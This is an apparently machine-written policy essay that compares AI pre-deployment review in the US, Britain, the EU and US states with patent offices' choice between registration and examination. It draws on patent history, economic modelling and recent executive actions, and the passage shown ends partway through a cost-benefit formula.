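# What AI Regulators Can Verify Before a Model Is Released, Judged by the Record of Patent Offices

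## How registration differs from examination, and who reviews AI models now

Pre-deployment review is any check that an outside body makes on an AI model before the developer releases it to users. It mostly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available at the time. Since 2023 the United States, Britain and the European Union have each set up a public body whose work includes such review. These bodies have very different legal powers, but all of them know far less about a model than its developer does, and each has a small staff and perhaps a few weeks to catch up.

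Patent offices have faced a similar problem for more than a century. An official must accept or refuse an inventor's claim in limited time, without having seen the invention work. Some offices only register claims and others examine them, and researchers have measured the workload, mistakes and gaming that result. The precedent is limited because a bad patent costs people money until a court cancels it, whereas nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published.

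### What an office learns from a filing

A review body is the public agency that receives, registers, tests or approves models. Suppose a developer sends it the statement "this model cannot help a novice build a weapon", with a forty-page account of the developer's own tests.

In a formality check, a clerk looks at whether the filing is complete and in the right form. The clerk checks that it identifies the version of the model, that a responsible officer has signed it, and that it has a section on test methods if the rules require one. This takes no knowledge of biology or chemistry. The clerk would send back a filing that lacked a version number, but would pass one in which each test subject had spent only twenty minutes with the model.

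In registration, the review body accepts a filing once the required documents are present, without judging whether their contents are true or sufficient. The register then proves what the developer claimed about a given version of the model, and when. This has some value if a novice later does build a weapon with the model's help, because the developer cannot deny having made the claim, and a prosecutor or plaintiff can use the filing. But the review body has learned nothing about the model itself that it could vouch for.

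In substantive examination, the reviewer judges whether the model meets the legal standard, using evidence it has sought or tested itself. For the imaginary filing, an examiner would first have to establish what the claim means. This includes whether "help" means more help than a search engine gives, and whether the model lacks knowledge of the subject or has it but withholds it because of safeguards (the refusals, filters and account monitoring that developers add to prevent misuse). The examiner would then need access to the model, novices or some substitute for them to test it with, and experts to score the results. Official US methods for such questions were still in draft in late 2026. On 24 November, the government's AI testing centre asked for public comment on a document announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the amount by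 which a model raises what a person can do, and "SI", for super intelligence, is US agencies' current label for advanced AI.

Even a thorough examination would not prove the filing true. "Cannot" covers every possible prompt, so no number of failed attempts can prove the claim, though a single success would refute it. An examiner can report only that the testers found no way to do it, and how much that finding tells us depends on who they were and how much access and time they had. An examiner with two days and a restricted version of the model might learn little more than the clerk did.

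Reviewers can make two kinds of error. A false approval lets through something that fails the standard, such as a model that gives novices too much help. A false refusal blocks or delays something that meets the standard. Holding back a harmless model for a month is a mild false refusal, because users lose a month of its benefits. An office that only registers claims makes no false refusals on the merits, but it lets through every untrue claim filed in the correct form. Counting either kind of error requires a standard. Patent law supplies one, but no US federal statute sets how much help to a novice is too much.

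### A patent application, from filing to challenge

The US Patent and Trademark Office examines patent applications. *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the procedure. An application consists mainly of a specification, which explains the invention and how to make and use it, and a set of claims, which define what the applicant wants to own. The applicant must also disclose earlier patents relevant to the invention. At intake, the office checks only that every part is there. Contractors then classify the application by technology so that it reaches an examiner with suitable training.

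The examiner applies four main requirements: the subject matter must be of a kind the law allows, the invention must be new and not obvious, and the application must disclose it clearly. To judge whether the invention is new and not obvious, the examiner searches the prior art, meaning earlier patents and publications. This search can take about half the hours available for an average application. Nobody builds the device, and the office hardly ever asks for a working model (perpetual-motion machines are the well-known exception), so patent examination is mostly a comparison of one document with others.

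The examiner sends the applicant a first decision, with reasons, in a letter called the first office action. If the examiner rejects the claims, the applicant can argue back or amend them, usually by narrowing them. The examiner then reviews the file again and issues a final decision, although an applicant whose claims have failed can still ask for further examination or appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the office. If the claims succeed, the office issues the patent once the applicant has paid certain fees, and the patent can last up to 20 years from the filing date. Rivals can still challenge it before the same board or in the federal courts, so even an office that examines every application leaves some errors to be corrected later.

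In these steps, the patent office has to make a case for refusal before the applicant has to defend the application. Section 102 of the US Patent Act begins "A person shall be entitled to a patent unless" and then lists disqualifying facts. Section 132 requires the office to give its reasons when it rejects a claim. The federal appeals court that hears patent cases explained in *In re Oetiker* (1992) that the examiner carries the first burden, and that the applicant is entitled to the patent if the examiner cannot make out a case against the application. An examiner who strongly suspects that an invention is old must therefore still grant the patent if they cannot find the document that would show it. The presumption in the applicant's favor gets stronger after the grant, because section 282 requires courts to treat the patent as valid until a challenger proves otherwise.

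A poor search and a truly original invention therefore produce the same result. Novelty, like the "cannot" in the imaginary filing, is a claim that something does not exist. One document can disprove it, and an empty search is weak support for it. Under the patent rule, a review body would have to clear the model unless its own staff could demonstrate the harm. Drug regulators instead make the company show that its product is safe and effective. Any law on AI review has to choose who bears the burden of proof, and with a short deadline that choice may decide more cases than the testing does.

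The office also measures examiners' output in units called counts. An examiner earns 1.25 counts for the first office action and up to 0.5 for a later step, such as the second action after an amendment. The office sets each examiner's output goal according to seniority, the complexity of the technology and the hours spent on examination. Examiners earn counts for completing a step, and supervisors judge quality separately on a sample of the work. GAO concluded that this system gives examiners a reason to concentrate on the initial examination and spend less time on the later stages, however much new material the applicant sends in reply.

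### The US testing centre and its agreements

The American body that looks most like an examining office for AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The government founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and gave it its present name in autumn 2026. NIST's description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, says the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It mentions no power to demand a model or delay its release.

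What the centre sees before release therefore depends on what developers have agreed to show it. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes them as giving NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. They did not provide for informing the public about the tests, and they did not cover other frontier companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since signed too, and that the Commerce Department has renegotiated the two older agreements. The centre can also assess open-weight models from companies that have not signed. It did not need permission to assess GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June 2026, but it had no chance to act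 before copies of the model spread.

The centre's place in government is unsettled. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026); until then it had depended on executive-branch decisions. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited to co-manage the centre six months earlier. These details come from Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. By 8 November, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according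 to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a version of the same wire story, added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It still issues guidance, as its draft on uplift two weeks later shows. But outsiders cannot judge its tests without being able to read them, whereas anyone can look up an examiner's reasons for granting a patent.

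### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump created a second process alongside the centre's agreements and gave security agencies the leading role. Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build two things.

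The first was a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer is not guaranteed to see how its model scored. NIST has only a consulting role in building the process, and the order does not mention NIST's testing centre.

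The second was a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under confidentiality and security conditions, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early. The 30 days come before the planned release to those partners, which may come well before the public release.

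Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Section 5 provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A developer who thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not appeal under the order, whereas a patent applicant can appeal to a board and then to the courts.

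Under the definitions above, the order provides for testing but not for an examination's verdict. Government staff may gather their own evidence, as an examiner does, but a model that crosses the threshold only becomes "covered" and does not fail. When the 30 days run out, the developer may go ahead even if the testers have found something alarming, because the order gives them no power to refuse. The testing is also limited to cyber capabilities. If the weapon in the imaginary filing were a pathogen, the cyber benchmarks would have no bearing on the claim, and any government test of it would have to come through CAISSI's agreements.

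Observers disagree about how voluntary the process is in practice. The Congressional Research Service treated it as voluntary and worried that major developers might decline, that the criteria might be too narrow, or that the review might be too short to find the risks. Critics of the administration doubt that companies have a real choice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only", and Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release their products, without any legal authority to do so. The wording of the order does not support the critics, but an episode mentioned by the Congressional Research Service does: the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to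 a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that has seen this happen may not feel free to decline an invitation, whatever section 3(c) provides.

### The framework of August 2026

The administration finished the framework roughly on time but has kept it secret. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the details were final but did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Some companies had already been sharing models without the framework. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available ahead of release (Forlini, 2026, *Fortune*).

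Outsiders know about the contents from people who attended or heard about the White House meetings with industry. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, cites such sources as saying that a model is covered if it is closed, is among the most advanced available and could endanger national security, but that the last two conditions have no clear definition. The framework excludes open models. During the 30 days, the agencies would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log every access. Officials from several parts of the administration would share the review. Companies also heard that they should hand over models as close as possible to the release version, which makes the test more relevant but leaves less time to act on the results.

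A second story, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, reported that attendees at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the document and were relying largely on memory. Sources still did not know how to approach the government, who would review the models or which models were covered. One source described the definition as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". Even a formality check is hard to imagine under these conditions, because a developer cannot tell whether its filing is complete.

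Attempts to get the text published have so far failed. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for it on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, and CBS News found it still unpublished on 10 September. A few days later the government released 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that these revealed the framework only "very partly". On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release the rest. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the office's letter, which covers 30 records totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached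 in September. These reports, from early November, are the latest known.

Of the 30 withheld records on the list, 28 are messages to AI laboratories naming trusted partners whom the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The messages are dated from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were evidently clearing partners more than a month before the framework was final.

### Britain and the European Union

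The British government opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers set it up without a statute, as a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like CAISI, it tests the models that developers choose to share. In late 2024, though no law required developers to take part, the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published reports on both.

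The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal enforcement powers. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. If the Commission still has doubts after reading the paperwork, it can demand more information and obtain access to the model, including its source code, to evaluate it. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can impose fines. On the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

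A developer in Europe would put something like the imaginary filing into its risk documentation because the law requires an assessment, and officials could later test the claim without the developer's consent. In patent terms, this is registration, but officials have the power to examine. The Act does not require the provider to wait for an examination before releasing the model.

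## The case for registration without examination

Supporters of a model registry would begin with only a duty to file, which European law combines with a power to examine. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that developers of the largest models tell the government, in confidence, how big each model is, how they trained it and on what data, and what they know it can do. They would not have to hand over the model itself or the training files. Developers who made misleading or inadequate filings would face penalties, at the least removal from the register, and the law would forbid anyone to deploy an unregistered model or buy its services. The suggested threshold for registration was slightly above GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

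Supporters of registration argue that governments know too little about advanced AI models. Officials learn only what companies choose to disclose, and each company can only guess what its rivals are building. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) compares a model registry with land registers, legal surnames and vehicle identification numbers. A state has to know that a thing exists, and who is responsible for it, before it can tax or regulate it. On this view, the registration threshold marks the point where the government can no longer keep track of the technology, which may be well below the level at which models become dangerous. Leading scientists disagree about whether advanced AI threatens humanity, and a government can register models without first deciding who is right.

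The register would also let officials compare filings from every developer, which no single developer can do. Suppose one company reports that its new model can find a dangerous class of software flaw, and three others with models of similar size report no test for it. An official with no laboratory can notice the gap and write to the three companies. Gaps like this are probably the most useful thing registry officials could find on their own, and finding them takes a few competent readers.

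### Cheap, quick and modest

A registry mainly collects information the developer already has on file. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that it cover the developer's identity, the model's size and general design, the computing power and data used to build it, the security around it, the results of any tests the developer ran, and how the developer monitors the model after release. Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year, and would pay a percentage of annual turnover if they failed to comply. The proposal does not require a licence or set a mandatory safety standard.

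A duty to disclose is also easy for an inexperienced agency to write. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, an assessment of four kinds of AI regulation, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out that officials can demand everything "material" without understanding the finer points of how developers build language models. They would need that understanding to set a pass mark.

Supporters see an advantage in a regulator not ruling on whether a model is safe. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that if developers with full access to their own models cannot predict or remove the models' failures, a government certificate gives "at most a false sense of security". A register entry gives no such assurance, though a court can still use the entry against a company that lied in it.

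The strength of that threat depends on who can read the filing. Asimov's Addendum's *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah* takes the annual and quarterly reports of American public companies as its model, because material disclosures give auditors, bankers and journalists facts they can use. Guha and colleagues are more cautious about the comparison, because securities disclosure has well-funded shareholders who can sue over a misstatement and analysts who turn technical reports into prices and ratings. A confidential register has no such shareholders or analysts. Hadfield and colleagues chose confidentiality to protect trade secrets, which is a reasonable tradeoff for fuller filings, but it leaves government staff as almost the only people who could catch a false one.

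Hadfield proposes enforcing registration through customers. Commercial buyers of AI services would have to check that a model is registered, perhaps automatically each time their software calls it, just as employers must check that a new worker may legally work in the country. The government could then use what Hadfield calls an "off-switch", suspending a model's registration to halt most commercial use of it within hours.

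The switch would work best on models that customers reach through the developer's own servers. A business that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it, and Hadfield leaves open whether the duty to check should cover internal use. She adds that open-weight models fell below the proposed threshold because they were considerably smaller than GPT-4, but by 2026 the leading ones were more capable than GPT-4. Someone must also have a reason to use the switch, and without examination that reason has to come from a developer's filing, an accident or an informant.

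### When nobody enforces the filing

Guha and colleagues doubt that registration is as cheap as it looks, because someone has to check whether the entries are accurate. Their main example is the US register of clinical trials, where sponsors must post their results. They cite an investigation by the journal *Science* that found almost 55% of a sample of trials had broken the reporting rules. The law allowed penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials at the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health avoided imposing them.

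That failure had little to do with scientific judgement, since a clerk can tell when a result is late. The agencies could easily detect the violation and had a penalty for it, yet most sponsors in the sample still failed to comply. Regulators running a model registry would face the same choice about whether to enforce the rules the first time a major developer filed late or gave too little detail in a section.

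The federal government has done little better with a register of its own software. A 2020 executive order required agencies to publish inventories of how they use AI. At best, half of the agencies known to use AI did so, Guha and colleagues report, and Customs and Border Protection at first declined to class its facial scanning as AI. The agencies had no trade secrets to sell, but they still disagreed about what the inventories should include.

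Hedge funds, however, misreported less after they had to register, apparently because they changed their internal governance in response. Registration may therefore make filings more accurate even if officials don't check each one, at least among firms that expect someone to look eventually. It also gives each model a fixed name, so an official who receives two accident reports can tell whether they concern the same system.

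The number of filings could undo some of this. When Guha and colleagues wrote, the Hugging Face website alone hosted more than 120,000 models. A low threshold for registration would make the few important filings hard to find, and a threshold based on computing power would miss small models made more capable by better methods.

### What AI filing laws ask for

Hadfield wrote in February 2026 that the United States still had no registration regime specifically for AI. (China has registers for algorithms and chatbots.) Two American states have since come close to having such a regime, each in a different way.

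California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and describes any role outside evaluators played. They may redact trade secrets and security details.

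Developers send some of the material to the state instead of publishing it. They must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The Act does not require any agency to check whether any of this material is accurate, so California is most likely to learn of a false report from someone inside the company. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protects employees who report dangers, and lets the state Attorney General seek up to $1 million per violation.

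New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments in 2026 brought it close to the Californian text. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a statement with the office of who they are and who owns them, which is registration in the ordinary sense. Developers fund the office, which can make rules and publish reports. It may in time hire people who can read a risk assessment critically, but the statute does not require developers to wait for their review before releasing a model.

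The EU collects filings in two places. The first is the Commission, which receives the systemic-risk notification described earlier. The provider must include information showing that the model meets the condition, and may argue that it nevertheless poses no systemic risk. The Commission must answer that argument, but it judges only whether the heavier duties apply. The Commission must also publish a list of the models concerned. Most of the technical documentation stays with the provider until officials ask for it. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice promise more, including a safety report on each such model, normally by the time they release it.

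The second place is a database of high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in fields such as recruitment or law enforcement. An early draft of the Act would also have put foundation models in a public database, which Hadfield and colleagues opposed, and the final text dropped that requirement. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Europe therefore has a short, partly public register of models and a larger register of uses that has hardly begun.

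### The American patent register, 1793 to 1836

The same idea had a longer trial in patent law. The first US Patent Act, in 1790, allowed any two of the Secretary of State, the Secretary of War and the Attorney General to grant a patent if they thought the invention "sufficiently useful and important". Thomas Jefferson, as Secretary of State, did much of the work. The three men had other duties, and they granted 57 patents in three years.

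Congress gave up examination in 1793. From then on an inventor who swore an oath, filed a description and paid $30 received a patent from the State Department, and the courts decided whether it was valid. Within three years of the grant, anyone could also ask a federal district court to repeal a patent that its owner had obtained by false suggestion. By July 1836 the government had issued nearly 10,000 patents, almost all of them under this system.

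In April 1836, a Senate committee under John Ruggles of Maine reported that a considerable share of the patents granted without examination were worthless and void, because they overlapped with one another or covered what was already public. Lawsuits were multiplying. Some people copied machines from the models on display in the Patent Office, made a trivial change, and applied for a patent in the next room. They sold rights under it to buyers who took the government's seal as proof that the patent was valid. Congress restored examination that July and created a Patent Office with a professional examiner.

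Ruggles was arguing for his own bill, and he was an inventor who received patent number 1 under the new law, so his report is weaker evidence than a count of void patents would be. Its account of the fraud is still instructive. Anyone who had read the statute knew that registration did not certify an invention as new, but the buyers had not read it. A developer could advertise its model as "federally registered" in the same way, and if a rule required every customer to check for registration, customers would learn to treat the entry as a mark of approval.

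### South Africa

South Africa kept registration into the twenty-first century. Its Patents Act of 1978 refers to examining applications, but in practice the office has checked the formalities and left novelty to the courts. Campaigners for cheaper medicines have often criticised this system by comparing the 2,442 pharmaceutical patents South Africa granted in 2008 alone with the 278 that Brazil, which examines applications, granted between 2003 and 2008. The figures appear to come from *Pharmaceutical Innovation, Incremental Patenting and Compulsory Licensing* (2011), Carlos Correa's study of five developing countries for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries in Geneva.

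At face value, the yearly ratio is about 50 to 1, but examination cannot account for all of it. Brazil only began to allow patents on medicines in the late 1990s. Applications there often waited about a decade for a decision, and pharmaceutical ones also needed the health regulator's consent. The low number of grants in 2003 to 2008 therefore reflects delays as well as refusals. A fair test would follow the same inventions through both offices and compare the final decisions. The figures do show that an office that only registers patents approves applications quickly and in large numbers, as its defenders promise.

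Registration without examination can attract applicants who have no commercial use for the patent. Chinese local governments used to pay firms and universities for obtaining foreign patents, and South Africa granted a patent to any applicant whose paperwork was correct. Some applicants filed there to collect the subsidy, with no plan to sell anything in the country. In 2021 China's patent office told local governments to stop subsidising applications and to phase out payments for granted patents by 2025. The South African office could not have solved the problem by itself, because a formality check cannot distinguish an application filed for a subsidy from one filed for a real invention. In July 2021 it granted a patent that named an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor, after the American, British and European offices had refused the same applicant because no human inventor was named.

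South Africa's cabinet approved a policy in May 2018 to introduce substantive examination in stages, starting with selected fields, and the patent office had already begun to recruit and train examiners. Three years later the office still granted the DABUS application after checking only formalities. Hadfield hopes that the staff of an AI registry would build up expertise and become the "seed crystal" of a future regulator, but decades of registering patents did not give South Africa a body of examiners. From the outset, a registry would have to hire people who can judge a model and give them time to read the filings, and most of the savings from registration come from not doing this.

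### Schankerman and Schuett's model

Nobody can observe what would have happened if the same country had run both systems at once. *Patent Screening, Innovation, and Welfare* (Schankerman and Schuett, 2020) uses an economic model to estimate it. The model divides inventions into high and low types. A high type costs more to develop than its inventor could earn without a patent, so it will be developed only if a patent is available. A low type would be profitable without a patent, so granting one raises prices and brings society nothing in return. Only the inventor knows the development cost, so owners of low types apply too.

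The patent office passes every high type and catches a low type with probability *e*, the intensity of examination. Let *V* be the extra profit that a patent brings, *f* the fee on application and *p* the fee after grant. The owner of a low type will apply whenever

(1 − *e*)(*V* − *p*) > *f*.

Under registration *e* is zero, and the condition for a low type to apply becomes *V* > *f* + *p*. A high type needs *V* to exceed the fees by at least the development cost it could not otherwise recover, so any fee high enough to deter low types also deters high types. With examination, a fee can deter low types without also deterring high types. If a patent is worth $1 million and the office catches half the low types, an application fee of $600,000 deters a low type, whose expected gain is only $500,000. A high type that is $300,000 short of covering its costs still comes out ahead.

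Defenders of registration rely on the next stage, the courts. The inventor offers a licence to a competitor, who can accept it or challenge the patent. Schankerman and Schuett assume that the court never makes a mistake. Even under that assumption, most bad patents survive because going to court costs money.

Suppose a valid patent would cost the competitor $3 million in lost profit and a lawsuit would cost it $1 million. If the owner asks for the full $3 million, suing is worthwhile only if there is at least a one-in-three chance that the patent is bad. The owner of a bad patent can also lower the price to $1 million, and then the competitor gains nothing by suing even if it is certain to win. In the model, such an owner keeps the royalty on each unit high and pays the competitor a lump sum in exchange, so consumers pay as much as they would under a valid patent. Competitors also sue less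 when they believe that most patents are good, so bad patents can go unchallenged even if courts never make mistakes.

The model is calibrated to match seven facts about the United States, including the share of applications granted (71.2%), the share of patents that end up in court (1.71%), and the share of challenged patents that judges uphold (57.6%). In this calibration, 60% of applications are low types. The patent office rejects 48% of those, which leaves low types with 44% of all granted patents. Only about one patent in ten is valuable enough to face a real threat of challenge, and two-thirds of the low types in that group buy their way out of one.

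Schankerman and Schuett then removed examination from their model and lowered the fees to match. The cost of handling an application fell by about 65%, from $4,474 to $1,546, which supports the claim that registration is cheap. But welfare fell by 5.2%, and the social value of the patent system became negative, meaning the country would do better with no patents at all. They had put the loss at 6.7% in a 2020 column about an earlier version of the paper, and people still sometimes quote that figure. The March 2021 revision lowered the estimate without changing the conclusion.

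Nearly all of the welfare loss comes from a 73.8% rise in deadweight loss, the value of the sales that never happen because a patent keeps the price up. Measured against the model's baseline, that increase is roughly a hundred times what the office saves by not examining. Litigation costs rise by 11%, and innovation by high types barely changes. Fees can't make up for the loss, since they have little effect on welfare unless examination is already very strict.

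Several assumptions push the result in this direction. By definition, a low type's patent does no good, not even by making the invention public. Examination costs money but never leads the office to refuse a deserving application. The model also assumes that the legal test of obviousness matches the economic definition of a low type, which overstates how accurate the law is. The harm also depends on companies being free to pay competitors to accept high royalties. In Schankerman and Schuett's model, banning such payments while leaving examination unchanged raises welfare by 3.6%, more than the best possible patent-office policy does.

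Registration does worse than examination even when courts are assumed to be perfect, an assumption that favours registration. The estimate of how well the office screens is less secure. University of Akron's *Using Economic Models to Evaluate the Efficacy of U.S. Patent Examination* describes a later model, also co-written by Schankerman, that rates American screening as relatively effective, largely because examiners are well motivated. If that is right, abolishing examination would give up more than the 48% figure suggests. The model is also weak evidence on whether the current system is a success. In it, patents as they now work add about 0.3% to welfare, and a modest change in the assumptions could erase that gain, whereas the finding against registration has much more room for error.

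Some legal scholars have suggested moving to registration, and Mark Lemley has argued that it makes little sense to examine closely when so few patents ever matter. In the model, however, which was developed with this proposal in mind, patents that nobody litigates still raise prices.

### A filing that confers no monopoly

Supporters of an AI registry can accept that model and reply that it describes a different kind of filing. A registered patent lets its owner stop other people from using an invention, or charge them for it. That power produces the deadweight loss, the void patents of the 1830s and the bargains between owners and competitors, and it accounts for almost all of the 5.2% in Schankerman and Schuett's calculation. An entry in a model registry gives the developer no such power. If the entry is false, competitors can still build what they like, and the public is in much the same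 position as if the developer had filed nothing, except that there is now a signed statement to use against the company.

The reply is sound on the harm from a wrong entry, but two problems remain. Guha and colleagues warn that heavy filing duties could favour large companies and burden the open-source researchers who supply much of what outsiders know about these systems. Under the buyer-check rule, an entry would also confer a right after all, the right to sell, so a developer could gain from a careless or dishonest filing. A short form and a high threshold would limit the first problem, but the incentive to misfile grows as the registry gets stronger.

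The reply also changes what the registry is compared with. A false patent filing does harm through the right the office grants, whereas a dangerous model does harm through its release, which would go ahead with or without an entry. A registry can hardly do worse than no review at all, and it adds a record, but it misses whatever a working examination would have found before release. A company that wrongly believes its model cannot help a novice build a weapon would file in good faith, and the registry would have no reason to suspend the entry until a rival reported the danger or someone used the model to build a weapon.

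## The case for examination before release

Supporters of examination want an official to find a developer's honest mistakes before the model is released. They argue that some harm from a release is permanent, that a developer should not be the only judge of its own product, that a reviewer can find a danger in the time available, and that the harm avoided outweighs the delay. Their case depends on all four claims. For instance, if reviewers cannot detect the danger, a veto adds delay without protecting anyone.

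### Harm that outlasts the release

In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) singles out four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It chose these because the possible harm is "severe, difficult to reverse" and plausible in the near term. The threat of a lawsuit makes most manufacturers careful, and damages can compensate most victims of a faulty product, but neither works well for an epidemic, which could cost more than any company could pay.

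Critics may reply that a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it cut off every customer from two models after a government order. If withdrawal takes hours, officials could allow the release, watch closely and intervene when something goes wrong. But withdrawal only stops future use. Attackers keep the data they have stolen and the instructions they have copied, and the damage may not show for months. The critics' argument is therefore stronger for harm that builds up gradually, such as fraud, than for harm that one user can do in an afternoon.

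Open-weight models are therefore the clearest case for examination. But the American framework of August 2026 excludes them, so the government reviews the models that a company could most easily withdraw.

### Who judges the product

A developer decides how hard to look for dangers in its own model, and it may lose a launch if it finds a serious one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded part of this in a September essay. His company's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), claims that developers have weakened their safety commitments over the past year and allegedly reinterpreted requirements they had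 set for themselves.

Even if most companies behave well, one that does not can endanger the public. Amodei made this point in November and concluded that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

Governments are poor judges too, for two reasons that Amodei himself gives in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Regulators often lack the information they need, an argument he traces to the economist Friedrich Hayek. People also cannot foresee the effects of a technology until it is too late to manage them easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. In 2023 and 2024 he thought that, given these objections, only transparency rules were justified. He now thinks the risks are definite enough to test for, mainly because of the hacking ability of Claude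 Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model.

Amodei also has an interest in the outcome. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that his June proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. He could still be right that someone outside the company should check its work. The suspicion matters more when a developer proposes the standard models must meet, as Anthropic later did.

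### Finding the danger in time

Mythos is also the best available evidence that an outside body can find a dangerous capability. Anthropic held the model back from general release and gave it to selected companies and the government. Lawfare reports that Britain's AI Security Institute then found that the model could carry out, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person 20 hours. But the institute had a strong reason to look, because Anthropic had already warned of the danger. The result shows that government testers can confirm a developer's warning, but it is weaker evidence that they would catch a danger the developer had missed or played down.

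Cyberattacks are also unusually easy to score, because the tester can see whether the attack got into the network. But Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI systems speeding up the development of their successors), and that the methods for cyber, chemical and biological risks are not settled either. Supporters can answer that an agency should begin with the risks it can measure. That is a sensible way to start, but a model could then pass the examination without being tested for the dangers that worry many researchers most.

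### The price of waiting

Whether delay is worthwhile depends on several quantities that the two sides rarely separate. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous enough to hold back, *d* the chance that the reviewer notices, *H* the harm the model would do, and *s* the share of that harm that holding it back would really prevent. If *C* is the average cost of reviewing a model, including the lost benefits of harmless models stuck in the queue, review pays when

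*p* × *d* × *s* × *H* > *C*.

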